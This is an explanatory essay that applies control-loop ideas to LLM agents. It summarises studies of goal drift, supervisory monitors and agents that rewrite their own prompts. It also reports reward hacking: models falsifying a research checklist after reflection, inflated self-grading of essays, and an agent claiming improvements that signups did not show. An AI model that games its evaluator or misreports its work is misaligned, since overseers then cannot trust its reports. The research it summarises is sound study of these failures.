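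Signs of hesitation are also an imperfect guide to errors. In *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured instability within a single response by combining the model's uncertainty about its next token with how much its predictions shifted from one token to the next. Higher peaks predicted wrong answers on GSM8K, but some wrong answers were "stable-but-wrong" and showed little disturbance. On a logical reasoning benchmark, instability tended to accompany right answers. Stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors, and Li proposes that this is because their errors are "deeper" and resist self-correction.

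### The cost of a late correction

In the word-count example, the agent always has another round to reverse an overshoot. A real run ends, and an agent may build many steps on an early mistake. Chen and colleagues found a related pattern within single responses by Llama 3.2 1B. The model answered correctly 46% of the time when instability peaked in the first quarter of the response, but only 14% of the time when it peaked in the second half. The late group contained just 14 responses, and the researchers do not claim that the timing caused the errors.

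Checking the reasoning while the model is still writing can shorten the delay. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a system that extracts each mathematical claim as the model completes it and verifies the claim in the background. If the check fails, the system stops the model, deletes everything after the faulty step and adds a short correction. For example, the correction may give the differing values of an equation's two sides without supplying the right derivation. The model then continues from there. The system allows three rollbacks per question, which limits how long the cycle of failed checks and corrections can continue.

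*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) describes a run in which a second model, acting as advisor, reviewed a coding agent's work every five steps. At step 10, the agent opened the file at the location of the bug. The advisor wrongly concluded that the agent had not found it and recommended more exploration, so the agent explored for five more steps. After step 15, the advisor suggested a repair, but the agent had already decided to finish and submitted its work with the bug still there. The failure involved both a wrong diagnosis and a delay, since the advisor had no chance to correct its mistake until the next review.

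Their own system, LivePlan, checks every action before the agent carries it out. Fixed rules detect ten patterns, such as editing code before locating the bug, submitting without a test, or repeating an action. LivePlan gives advice only when a rule detects a problem, using either a prepared message or the advisor. For the more serious patterns, it also blocks the action, up to five times in a row.

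Oscillation is one of these serious patterns, but the rule covers any repeated loop of actions or thoughts, so an agent that runs the same failing command four times counts as oscillating. In control terms, this agent is stuck. Reducing its gain would not help because it is making no effective correction. Under LivePlan, the agent instead receives a prepared message with a reminder that the result has probably not changed and a request to consider a better action.

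Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice on Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems. The last two columns compare each kind with a run without advice.

| Agent's model | Solved without advice | Solved with advice every five steps | Solved with LivePlan | Successes lost: periodic advice / LivePlan | Failures rescued: periodic advice / LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
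| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% | 16 / 2 | 35 / 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% | 11 / 2 | 42 / 38 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% | 17 / 7 | 22 / 21 |

Periodic advice rescued slightly more failed tasks than LivePlan with all three models, but LivePlan did better overall because it caused far fewer successful runs to fail. Similarly, in self-review, a low error-introduction rate can matter more than a high correction rate. LivePlan also gave advice less often, averaging 1.5 times per run with MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 7.4 times for the periodic advisor.

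In all 244 runs that LivePlan rescued across its experiments, the first intervention came in the first third of the run. Without the same figure for the runs that LivePlan failed to rescue, this is only weak evidence that early correction is better. The rules may detect most problems early, whether or not the agent recovers. The comparison with periodic advice does not isolate timing either, because LivePlan also uses a different detector and can block actions. A better test of timing would give the same advice to matched runs after different delays, as Itkin did with numerical corrections.

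Some of the difference is also chance. When Liu and colleagues ran the agents twice without advice, between 12% and 20% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. On the tasks with consistent outcomes, LivePlan still solved more than the periodic advisor with every model, by seven tasks out of 222 with DeepSeek-V3, five out of 234 with MiniMax-M2.5, and one out of 213 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

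## Drift of the reference value

Reference-value drift occurs when the standard itself changes, so that the loop pursues something other than the original goal. In the examples of oscillation, the reference value stayed fixed while the state swung around it. Suppose a hospital asks an agent for a balanced summary of 40 studies of a drug. The first few studies favour the drug, so the agent's first entries do too. The agent models each new entry partly on the earlier ones. By the thirtieth study, it treats an entry as finished once the entry makes a case for the drug, even though the request for balance is still in its context and nobody has asked for anything else.

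### Other reasons for a change of course

Researchers use "goal drift" for almost any departure from an agent's original goal, but these departures have different causes and need different fixes. An experimenter can separate the causes by rerunning the agent from an earlier point in the run with one thing changed.

| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-value drift | The agent copies the slant of its own earlier entries | Keep the request and replace the earlier entries with balanced ones: balance returns |
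| Loss of the goal text | The harness drops the request when the context fills up | Restore the original text: behaviour recovers |
| A competing instruction | A file contains a note from the manufacturer asking for emphasis on the benefits | Remove the note and leave everything else: behaviour recovers |
| A means mistaken for the end | The agent set out to collect figures on side effects and never returns to the summary | Supply the complete figures: the agent still goes on collecting |
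| A standard lowered after failure | After failing to open several studies, the agent decides that abstracts will do | Make the studies easy to open: the agent reads them in full again |
| Justified revision | The hospital has changed the dose it uses, and the agent proposes to leave out studies of the old one | Put the reason and the proposed change to the hospital: it agrees |

The restored request should go back to its original position rather than at the end of the context, where it would also be the most recent text. A reminder there can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never lost the original. Causes can also combine, since an agent without the request has less reason to ignore the manufacturer's note.

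An experimenter can find out which standard the agent now applies by using Powers's method and disturbing the work with one-sided entries. An agent that still aims for balance will correct them whichever side they favour, while one whose standard has drifted will correct only those that are too critical of the drug.

### Why the loop cannot detect its own drift

The comparator has no access to the original reference value, so if the reference value drifts towards the agent's current state, the discrepancy shrinks just as it would if the work had improved.

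A small model shows how much of a goal can disappear this way. Write *x* for the state and *r* for the standard. In each round the state moves towards the standard by a share *k* of the gap between them, and the standard moves towards the state by a share *a*:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *k*(*r*ₜ − *x*ₜ)

*r*ₜ₊₁ = *r*ₜ − *a*(*r*ₜ − *x*ₜ)

Suppose the state starts at 0 and the standard at 100. Each round, the state rises by 30% of the gap between them (*k* = 0.3) and the standard falls by 10% of it (*a* = 0.1), so the gap is multiplied by 1 − *k* − *a*, or 0.6. Because the state always moves three times as far as the standard, they converge at 75, which is 25 points below the original standard.

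| Round | State | Standard | Discrepancy the loop measures | Distance from the original goal | Discrepancy if the standard had stayed at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 90 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 48 | 84 | 36 | 52 | 49 |
| 3 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 21.6 | 41.2 | 34.3 |
| 6 | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.7 | 28.5 | 11.8 |
| Many | 75 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

The drifting loop ends with a discrepancy of zero, but its goal has shrunk by a quarter. After six rounds, its discrepancy is 4.7 and the sound loop's is 11.8, so anyone who monitored only the discrepancy would prefer the drifting loop.

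The share of the goal that disappears is *a*/(*a* + *k*), so it depends on how fast the standard moves (*a*) compared with the work (*k*). If the task is hard and *k* is only 0.05, the same drift removes two thirds of the goal, because slow progress gives the standard more time to move.

A steady disturbance is worse. Suppose something pushes the state down by 4 points every round. With a fixed standard, the state settles 13.3 points below it. With the moving standard, the discrepancy settles at 10 points, which looks better, but the state and the standard then both fall by one point per round without limit. An agent's goal has no such point scale, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but cannot predict a real agent's losses.

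### How people adjust their standards

Carver and Scheier expected people's standards to move in a similar way, especially standards for how fast they should be progressing. Someone who can't keep up first tries harder, and the standard gradually falls only after repeated failure. Someone who keeps exceeding a standard gradually comes to expect more. Carver and Scheier (1998), in *Affect*, add that a standard may come from a deadline, competition or a personal timetable, but affects a person's feelings only once the person has adopted it. Their example of a strict outside standard is medical school, where steady learning is adequate only if it is as fast as the programme requires. A student may become content with a slower pace, but the programme's requirement stays the same, and the difference will show in the next examination.

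Health researchers call such changes "response shift". *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies, found that ten of them reported evidence that patients had recalibrated the standards by which they judged their health. Many lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment if their health did not improve much. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* describes a person who rated a chronic pain at 7 out of 10, then had a more painful kidney stone and afterwards rated the same chronic pain at 5. Someone who had only the two ratings would record an improvement. If the patient also rated the earlier pain again on the new scale, both ratings would be 5 and the apparent improvement would disappear. Someone can check an agent in the same way by applying one standard, preferably the original, to both its early and its late work.

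Lowering a standard can be sensible. Brandtstädter and Rothermund (2002), in *The Life-Course Dynamics of Goal Pursuit and Goal Adjustment*, describe two ways of closing a gap between what people want and what they have. People can change the situation to suit their goals, which is the assimilative mode, or adjust their goals to the situation, which is the accommodative mode. Rasmussen, Wrosch and colleagues (2006), in *Self-Regulation Processes and Health*, propose that people who expect to succeed renew their efforts, while those who expect to fail tend to give up the effort and perhaps the goal. People can give up a goal and still keep the purpose behind it, because several lower goals can usually serve the same higher one, as when a runner with a ruined knee stays fit by swimming.

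### A slow loop that revises the goal

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, used the term ultrastability for a system with two feedback loops that work at different speeds. In Wang and colleagues' account, a fast inner loop keeps the system's important variables within set bounds. If the inner loop keeps failing, a slow outer loop changes the bounds.

In Ashby's own version, the bounds were conditions of survival, such as a tolerable body temperature, and they stayed fixed while the slow loop changed how the system behaved. His homeostat, an electrical machine from the late 1940s, switched to new random settings whenever one of its needles left the permitted range, and it kept switching until the needles stayed inside. An animal built on this plan could learn a new way to keep warm, but it could not change the range of body temperatures it tried to maintain.

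Wang and colleagues apply their version to LLM agents. The inner loop periodically reinserts the original task text into the context, maintains an explicit list of goals and subgoals, and triggers replanning when the agent strays. If the agent keeps straying, the outer loop reformulates the goal, divides it into different subgoals or asks a human. Wang and colleagues warn that a system that merges the two loops will be either too rigid or free to drift. They offer this as a design principle and report no experiment on it.

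The two-way model supports the first of their measures. Suppose each round also moves the standard a tenth of the way back to 100. Without a disturbance, the state and the standard both eventually reach 100. Under the steady push of 4 points, the standard stops falling at 86.7 and the state at 73.3. A weak but regular correction therefore limits a loss that would otherwise keep growing. It works only if the harness keeps a copy of the original goal that the agent's activity cannot change.

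The outer loop is harder to justify. It revises the goal when the agent persistently fails, but persistent failure also leads agents to lower their standards for no good reason. An agent that can't open half of the hospital's 40 studies has learned that its abilities and its goal don't match, but not which of them should change. The reason to revise the goal has to come from elsewhere, such as a higher goal that the present one no longer serves, or the person who set the goal.

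For a person, these often coincide. *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, an article on how to evaluate psychological therapies, credits Powers with pointing out that living things set their own standards, whereas a human operator sets the standard for a servo mechanism. *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals*, by Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues, could therefore study how giving up unattainable goals relates to people's own well-being. The hospital's agent is closer to the servo mechanism, so whether it should give up on the 40 studies depends on what the hospital needs.

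This suggests dividing authority by the level of the goal. The agent may freely revise the goals it derived for itself, such as the order in which it reads the studies, because it can check them against the request. It may propose a change to the request, but only the hospital can approve one. *Self-directed coaching* makes a similar distinction between adjusting a tactic and revising a goal, which learning theorists call single-loop and double-loop learning. One drawback of this division is that an agent that asks about every difficulty saves its user little work. The division also assumes that the user's goal deserves to be followed.

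### Drift in a simulated investment fund

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of how well agents keep to a goal. The agent manages a fictional firm's portfolio and can buy and sell shares at each step of the simulation, which represents one quarter. The system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, gives the agent a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Some shares suit this goal, while others suit a competing one, such as maximising profit.

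In one condition, messages pushed the agent towards the competing goal for 30 steps. They included news of more successful rivals, complaints from stakeholders, and irrelevant technical questions. Once the agent began to drift, it also received articles praising its new course. No message directly told it to change its goal. During the design of the experiment, the most effective messages appealed to the agent's helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example by describing the needs of pension funds.

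In another condition, the system prompt itself gave the agent a temporary goal, such as maximising profit until the fund held $5 billion, before it returned to reducing emissions. The agent had to notice when the fund reached this size and switch goals, and the researchers scored the next ten steps. This tests whether the agent mistakes a means for the end. A further condition added the outside pressure after the switch.

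The main score measures how much less of the available budget the agent puts into suitable investments under pressure than in a run without pressure. If the percentage falls from 80% to 60%, the agent scores 0.2. A second score, for drift through inaction, measures how many unsuitable shares from the temporary phase the agent failed to sell. Both scores count movement in the other direction as zero, so random variation can register as drift. If chance alone put an agent's percentage ten points too low in half of its runs and ten points too high in the other half, its main score would average 0.05.

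Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each condition. When the prompt stated the goal plainly, every model drifted under pressure. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to reduce emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make profits. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most with the profit goal, scoring over 0.9. The researchers nearly eliminated drift under pressure with a firmer prompt, in which they called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other one completely. The plain prompt had left room for interpretation. A fund manager who kept receiving complaints from stakeholders might reasonably conclude that the fund's priorities had changed, and acting on that conclusion is closer to revising the goal than to drifting from it.

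The firm prompt did not prevent drift when agents had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps, and longer phases increased drift in all four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was by far the most stable. Its purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, but after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens it failed to sell a few unsuitable shares. The models generally drifted more by keeping old shares than by buying new ones.

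To test whether distance from the goal text was enough to produce drift, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same total length. Most of the drift disappeared. In another experiment, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and actions with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of these nonsense replies, and the rise tended to be larger in the models that had drifted more to begin with.

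Arike and colleagues conclude that agents drift mainly because they continue the pattern of behaviour they find in their context. They call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The nonsense experiment also measures more than a change of goal, since an agent that merely produced more nonsense would make no investments and receive the maximum score. In a third experiment, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record than from its own, and Sonnet made its first unsuitable purchases after continuing from GPT-4o mini's record. Most of the differences in this experiment were also not significant.

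### Drift inherited from another agent

That exchange of records became the centre of a later study. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran newer models in the same simulated fund, usually with the profit goal and a still more explicit prompt. Their score for each step is

*GD*ₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable investments − unsuitable investments) / total budget

An agent with 80% of its budget in suitable shares and 20% in unsuitable ones scores 0.2. Unlike the earlier score, which accumulated over the run, this one returns to zero if the agent recovers.

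During 30 steps of direct pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted again, while drift in all the newer models stayed at or very near zero. In the next test, the newer models picked up one 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and continued it for ten more steps. Two other tests did not involve GPT-4o mini. In one, the goal in the system prompt changed after a model had pursued the old goal for 15 steps. In the other, a user message contradicted the system prompt from the start.

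| Model | Continuing the drifted run | New goal in the system prompt | User message against the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal | Followed the system prompt in every run |
| Qwen3 235B | Adopted the drift | Kept to the old goal | Followed the system prompt more often than any other non-GPT model |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Adopted the new goal | Usually followed the user |
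| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Adopted the new goal | Usually followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Adopted the new goal | Followed the system prompt more often than without reasoning |

Qwen3's results show why it is useful to distinguish the causes of drift. The model was fairly good at resisting an explicit competing instruction, yet it followed the example in another agent's record. Menon and colleagues likewise found that obedience to the system prompt poorly predicted resistance to drift. Losing the goal text can't explain Qwen3's failures either. In the test with a new goal, the system prompt contained the current goal, but both Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning still carried on as before. The researchers changed the prompt without telling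 the models, so a model may have missed the change, or noticed it and stayed consistent with its record.

In the two-way model, *a* measures how strongly past behaviour shifts the standard. GPT-5.1 behaved as though its *a* were close to zero. The models that adopted the drift used another agent's actions as part of their evidence about what they were supposed to do.

Some of the measured drift may involve no change in the agent's standard. In a harder test, the newer models took over after GPT-4o mini had completed a 32-step temporary phase and ten further steps. Most identified the right goal and spent new money on suitable shares, but failed to sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten steps. Menon and colleagues count the unsold shares as drift because the prompt required the agent to use its whole budget. But an agent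 that knows its goal and leaves part of the work undone has a fault in its output rather than in its standard, and a clearer instruction may fix it. When the prompt for the drifted run explicitly included shares already held, GPT-5 mini went from imperfect results to consistent success.

Resistance also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to go by medical need. The drift score was the share of patient pairs in the wrong order for the system goal. Only Qwen3 kept a notable amount of drift after taking over a drifted run. The other models may have recovered because the task was simpler than managing a fund. Any such score leaves out an agent's reasons for its choices. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and an agent that moved an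 uninsured patient forward to save a life would receive the same score as one that copied its predecessor.

The samples were small, with ten runs per condition in the fund and five in the emergency room, and the handover under pressure used a single drifted run. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study. Even so, an agent that resists pressure in a fresh run may not be as steady when it takes over a long record from a weaker agent.

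### A supervisor that reads the original goal

If an agent's own record causes its standard to drift, a supervisor with a separate copy of the goal might correct it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's first search identifies the actress it needs to answer a question, but the agent then makes three more searches about the same film. In another, a checking agent repeatedly rejects answers that already meet the user's request, because its own role is to accept only answers that are beyond doubt.

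Their steering agent reads the overall goal and the record so far, and at each step quickly judges whether an intervention could change the outcome. If the answer is yes, it reasons at greater length and writes one. The researchers trained both abilities by returning to intermediate points in earlier runs, trying several interventions at each, and comparing the final results with those of runs without intervention.

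On seven question-answering benchmarks, the untrained supervisor raised performance by 1.84 points. The trained one raised it by 6.66 points with fewer than one intervention per task, and by 17.11 points when it intervened as often as possible. In a team of five agents with different roles, the untrained supervisor lowered performance, while the trained one raised it by 5.34 points. Access to the original goal is not enough, since the untrained supervisor had it too. The gains also do not measure drift directly, because the training rewarded better final answers, and a supervisor can improve an answer by suggesting a useful search to an agent that has not drifted from its goal.

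### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In the cases so far, the written goal stayed the same or the experimenters changed it. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave models tools to rewrite their own system prompts. Each run began with an empty prompt. In every round, the model read its current prompt, drafted new versions, tested them in conversations, and then either adopted one or declared that it had finished. Six models were each run three times under each of three instructions: to do whatever they liked, to make themselves happier, or to make themselves better in whatever sense they chose. Each of the 54 runs was normally limited to 20 versions.

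Stroganov also tested whether the changes in the "better" runs were improvements. The same model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and under the new one, and a judge running on the old prompt chose between the unlabeled answers. A preference counted only if the judge chose the same answer when their order was changed. Using the old prompt for the judge is a good precaution against drift, because the new standard is then not used to evaluate itself.

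| Model | Runs in which it declared itself finished | Drafts it rejected | Audit: new better / old better / no reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% | Not audited |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

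The two Claude models stopped after about three versions on average. Most of their successes in the audit came from the first prompt they wrote. Of their six later changes, two made the prompt better, two made it worse, and two made no distinguishable difference. Across the five audited models, the first prompt beat an empty prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

The other models kept going for different reasons. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still had not stopped. Its prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words, but about 30% of the distinct words in a typical revision were new. GPT-4o described one revision as a significant improvement, but it mostly replaced adjectives and section labels, such as changing "Adaptive" to "Dynamic". When told to improve, Grok-4 added a word or two at a time to a list of virtues. GPT-5.1's prompts for improvement grew from roughly 800 words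 to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the shorter answers from earlier versions.

Gemini 3 Pro's standard oscillated. In one of the happiness runs, the model called itself the Weaver, then switched to the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry is dead and does not grow. It later described the Gardener as burdened with responsibility. The same few identities returned every four or five versions, each justified by a fault in the one before.

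Some stated values persisted. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first version on, and no model adopted deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power as a value. The wording was less stable, and in 22 of the 54 runs, all terms for at least one of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty disappeared from one version to the next. Sonnet cut one happiness prompt to eight words, which removed the terms for helpfulness and uncertainty. GPT-4o's happiness prompts lost every reference to being an AI, and one ended with the line "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy."

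A model can keep a value after the word for it disappears from the prompt, because habits acquired in training do not depend on the prompt. GPT-4o's audit results fit this explanation, since its answers stayed much the same while its prompt kept changing. In the simulated fund, Qwen3's written goal did not change, but its behaviour followed the record. The text of a goal is therefore an unreliable guide to the standard an agent applies, and an observer has to examine its behaviour as well.

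The audit compared each version only with the one just before it, so it could miss drift that builds up slowly. If each of 100 revisions removed 1% of what remained of some quality, a judge might notice none of the changes, yet together they would remove 63% of it. Comparing the answers under version 100 directly with those under version 1 would reveal the loss.

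## Feedback that the agent corrupts itself

A feedback loop fails when its sensor measures the state incorrectly, even if its reference value stays fixed. In many LLM agents, the sensor is the agent's own opinion of its work, so the same system produces both the work and the evidence about it. Feedback corruption occurs when that evidence does not reflect the true state.

Suppose a furniture company asks an agent to write the assembly leaflet for a bookcase, and wants 90 out of 100 buyers to build it without help. No buyer has seen the leaflet yet, so the agent reads each of its drafts and estimates how many buyers would succeed.

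### Four faults in the agent's estimate

The table follows four successive drafts under each kind of fault.

| Fault | Buyers who would succeed with drafts 1 to 4 | Agent's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 60, 70, 75 | 50, 60, 70, 75 |
| Random noise | 50, 60, 70, 75 | 57, 54, 73, 70 |
| Constant bias | 50, 60, 70, 75 | 65, 75, 85, 90 |
| Errors shared with the work | 50, 60, 30, 35 | 50, 60, 70, 75 |
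| Work optimised to please the evaluator | 50, 60, 57, 52 | 50, 66, 79, 90 |

The agent can reduce random noise by estimating the same draft several times and taking the average. Averaging doesn't remove a constant bias. An agent with a constant bias still ranks its drafts correctly, but it stops at 75 successes because it believes it has reached 90. A trial with enough real buyers would reveal the 15-point error, and the agent could subtract it from every later estimate.

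An error is harder to find when the agent makes it both in writing and in checking. While writing draft 3, the agent misreads the plan and tells buyers to fit a shelf upside down. It misreads the plan in the same way when it checks the draft, so it misses the mistake. Its estimates for the first two drafts were exactly right, so a trial of those drafts would not have revealed the problem.

Planting mistakes in a text is a common way to test a reviewer, but it can miss shared errors too. Suppose the agent makes 20 mistakes of its own, of which 5 are careless slips and 15 come from misreading the plan. It catches four of the slips and none of the misreadings. A tester who plants only slips will conclude that the agent catches 80% of mistakes, when it catches only 20% of its own.

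In the last row, the agent keeps any change that raises its estimate, such as confident headings and the phrase "in three easy steps". These changes make the leaflet look clear without helping anyone hold a shelf level, and they take space from the diagrams, so the error grows with each revision.

Optimisation can create a bias even if the evaluator has none. Suppose the agent writes ten equally good drafts, estimates the quality of each with a normally distributed random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, and keeps the draft with the highest estimate. Because the drafts are equally good, the agent keeps the one with the highest error, and its estimate will be about 15 points too high on average. With 100 drafts, it will be about 25 points too high.

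### Why more gain does not correct a bias

Write *x* for the true state, *r* for the goal, *b* for the constant amount by which the sensor reads too high, and *k* for the gain, as in the word-count example. The agent sees *x* + *b* instead of *x*, so

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *k*(*r* − *b* − *x*ₜ)

The corrections stop when the reading equals the goal, which happens when *x* = *r* − *b*. The loop therefore settles *b* below its goal. Subtracting *r* − *b* from both sides shows how it gets there:

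*x*ₜ₊₁ − (*r* − *b*) = (1 − *k*)(*x*ₜ − (*r* − *b*))

The gain appears only in the factor 1 − *k*, which determines how fast the leaflet settles. With a goal of 90, a bias of 15 and a first draft that would work for 50 buyers, it settles at 75.

| Round | Buyers who succeed, gain 0.3 | Agent's estimate | Buyers who succeed, gain 0.6 | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
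| 1 | 57.5 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 66.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 | 88.4 |
| 6 | 72.1 | 87.1 | 74.9 | 89.9 |
| Many | 75.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |

An agent that makes larger corrections in each revision reaches the wrong level sooner. The heater with sunlight on its thermometer was slightly different, because the room kept losing heat and a low gain passed on less of the thermometer's error. Edits to a leaflet last, so the agent's full measurement error carries over to the leaflet at any gain that lets the loop settle.

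Gain does change the effect of noise. If the estimate has no bias but a random error with standard deviation σ, the state fluctuates around the goal with a standard deviation of σ√(*k*/(2 − *k*)). When σ is 10, this is 4.2 points at a gain of 0.3 and 6.5 points at a gain of 0.6. Smaller corrections therefore help when the reviewer is erratic, but not when it is lenient.

For optimised work, suppose instead that a share *s* of every apparent improvement raises the estimate but not the state. If the first estimate is accurate, the estimate climbs from *x*₀ to *r*, while the state rises by only (1 − *s*)(*r* − *x*₀). The shortfall is *s*(*r* − *x*₀), so it depends on how much improvement the work needed. With *s* = 0.4, the leaflet ends at 74. If the cosmetic edits do harm, *s* exceeds 1 and the leaflet ends up worse than it began. At *s* = 1.2, it falls from 50 to 42 while the agent's estimate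 rises to 90.

### Rising marks for college essays

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate reward hacking in an ordinary self-critique loop, with human marks on the same scale for comparison. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Researchers had mostly studied it in training, where a model's internal settings change. In this loop, only the text in the model's context changed.

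One model acted as both judge and author to improve 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. As judge, it scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score, and wrote suggestions. As author, it used the scores and suggestions to rewrite the essay. The loop ran for five rounds.

The researchers recruited 23 people with a background in the humanities, who used the same marking guide. Three of them marked each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. The researchers also added an "offline" judge, the same model but with no access to the earlier drafts and comments and no influence on the revisions.

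With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge inside the loop gave the original essays about the same marks as the humans did. The judge's marks then rose well above the human marks and levelled off, while the human marks fell in the last round. The gap opened during the revisions, as the model of optimised work predicts, whereas a constant bias would have inflated the marks of the original essays too. Grammar was the only criterion on which the humans and the judge both saw continued improvement.

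The result depended on how many previous rounds each of the two roles could see, which the researchers set at either one or three. The judge and the humans diverged clearly when both roles saw one round, and diverged more when both saw three. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one role had more material than when both saw one.

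Pan and colleagues suspect that author and judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. But the offline judge was also the same model, and its marks stayed close to the human ones. If GPT-3.5 were just bad at judging essays, the offline judge's marks would have been off too, so the shared history must contribute something. The judge may give the author credit for following its advice, but then it should also have been too generous when the two histories had different lengths. With only 23 essays in each condition, that effect may have been too small to detect.

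### Better judges and better players

GPT-4 showed less of this reward hacking than GPT-3.5. It still marked too generously in the middle rounds, but the human marks rose towards the end instead of falling. Pan and colleagues took this as a sign that stronger models might be less susceptible.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, found the opposite trend in a different kind of loop. They gave OpenAI models a task, showed them the score, asked them to reflect on how to do better, and let them try again with the whole history in view. In the task with the most detailed results, a model could get a high score only by editing a checklist so that it appeared to have done research it had not. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 single attempts, but did it in 2% of the runs with reflection. The stronger models, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, almost never did it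 in single attempts, but did it in up to 97% of the runs with reflection.

The two findings are compatible because the experiments tested different abilities. In the essay loop, the model marked the essays, and a better judge is less likely to give bad work high marks. In the checklist task, the environment scored the work by a fixed rule, so only the model's skill at finding what the rule rewarded could vary. When one model both does the work and scores it, a more capable version is better at judging the work and at finding what earns a high score, and neither study shows which ability improves more.

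The checklist task also made honest success impossible, so its rates are weak evidence of how often models game a score they could earn properly. Some models tried to complete the missing research, even though it was too late according to the prompt, so not every case was deliberate deception.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, October 2026) describes a small experiment in which Qwen3.5-2B answered questions, mostly about itself, and then chose its own reward from 0 to 9 for use in training. The training method compares 16 answers to the same question and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Giving all 16 a high reward would therefore have no effect, but any wording that earns a higher reward than the other answers becomes more common. The model developed very different habits across 60 runs, one of which was to announce "Here is a complete and well-structured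 draft and a full Band 10/10." Zhong presents this as a toy project, but it is an unusually pure example of work optimised to please its evaluator, since the answer had become a favourable review of itself.

### A signup page with hidden results

The essay judge could read the whole essay, but often the result that matters lies outside anything the evaluator can read. Park and Choi (2026) tested such a case in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* An agent edited a website's signup pages to get more visitors to sign up. The visitors were simulated by a program that calculated how many of a fixed group would sign up, based on whether the page had a clear signup button, how large the page was, how many steps the process took and how long the text was.

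The agent could not reach this program, which ran on a separate network. Before every run, the researchers confirmed that the agent could not retrieve a secret text from it. The same simulated visitors returned after each change, so a bad change could not look good by chance.

Each run started from about 33 signups and lasted six rounds. In each round the agent proposed a change and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live, and the harness undid rejected ones. Park and Choi compared three evaluators, with three runs each:

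- The first accepted a change on the agent's own word that it was an improvement.
- The second was a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could make the page heavier and cost signups.
- The third was a grounded evaluator, meaning one that reads the state of the world instead of relying on the agent's account. It accepted a change only if signups rose.

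The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds of the nine runs, but signups stayed level or fell in 30 of them (56%). Because the claims never varied, they gave no information about which rounds had raised signups, however often they were right. They were also predictions, since the agent had just been asked to make an improvement and could not observe the result.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Real improvements rejected | Highest signups, average | Final signups, average |
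|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 18 | 10 (56%) | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
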